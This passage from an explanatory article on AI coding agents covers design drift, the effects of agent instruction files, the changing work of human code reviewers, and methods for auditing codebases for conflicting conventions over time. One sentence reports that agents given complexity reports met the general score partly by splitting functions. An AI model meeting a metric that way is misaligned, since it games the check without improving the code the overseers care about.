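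Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that written guidance may help in real projects. After projects adopted agents as their first AI tool, complexity rose 27% in those with instructions or other AI settings in their repository, compared with 53% in those without. Careful teams are more likely to write such files and may have produced better code anyway, so the researchers treat the result as a hypothesis. In a separate group of company projects, people had never revised 74% of the files after adding them, so the benefit, if real, doesn't seem to require much upkeep.

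Of these remedies, the complexity reports that Chapados and colleagues sent to agents have the best evidence of changing a trend, but they targeted a general score, which agents met partly by splitting functions. A test of a remedy for drift from a design would need a similar sequence of changes, a written architecture, and checks that the agents don't see.

### What human reviewers can take on

Judging the design is increasingly the human reviewer's job. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some said that AI tools now caught many small errors, leaving them free to think about the rest.

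The same developers reported more and larger changes to review, often from people who did not fully understand the code they were submitting. This led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI for reviewing said it helped with quality and speed, but they had no less difficulty keeping up. These are self-reports from the 9% who responded, and people under the most pressure may have been too busy to answer or especially keen to.

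*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) studied how people handle AI-written changes. In it, 59.5% of respondents described setting conditions before they would review one, such as a human explanation, disclosure of AI use or a named owner. One respondent wrote, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass." Only 9% mentioned using AI to sort or pre-check changes.

An explanation of each change helps a reviewer judge its purpose, and smaller changes are easier to read, but neither shows whether a change conflicts with code another agent wrote last month. To find conflicts, reviewers have to remember the earlier code or look for it, which becomes harder as the program grows and they read a smaller share of it.

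### Auditing the whole set

An auditor can look for such conflicts directly by reviewing the whole set. Checking 100 files against a written rule takes 100 comparisons. To find conflicts that no rule covers, the auditor might have to compare every pair of files, which is $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ comparisons. Searching for functions with similar purposes can reduce that number. Once the auditor has found two date formats, the team can choose one and write a rule.

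Lopopolo's team runs audits of this kind with background agents and calls them "garbage collection", after the automatic clearing of unused data from a computer's memory. Carlini assigned one agent to find duplicate code. Neither published a comparison with a project that had no such audits, so the audits' effect on drift is unknown.

An audit can distinguish drift from scatter only if it records when each file was written. Suppose an auditor takes 50 files from the oldest third of a program, 50 from the middle and 50 from the newest, and counts those with the wrong date format. If the counts are 5, 4 and 6, the program has scatter, and one round of corrections plus an automatic check may be enough. If they are 1, 5 and 10, the team should find out what changed before correcting anything. A rise from 1 to 10 is unlikely to be chance, though a rise from 3 to 6 easily could be. The auditor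 also has to check that the newer files do the same kind of work as the older ones.

Repeated audits can also show that a program is moving towards its design. In one project studied by Ghimire and Damian, the team was removing MUI, a library of interface components, so it told its agents not to import it. The code had 132 violations on the day the rule was written and 74 by the time of the study. Another project banned a data-format library from its business code, and the number of violations stayed at 107. A single scan would have found violations in both projects but couldn't have shown that only the first was reducing them.
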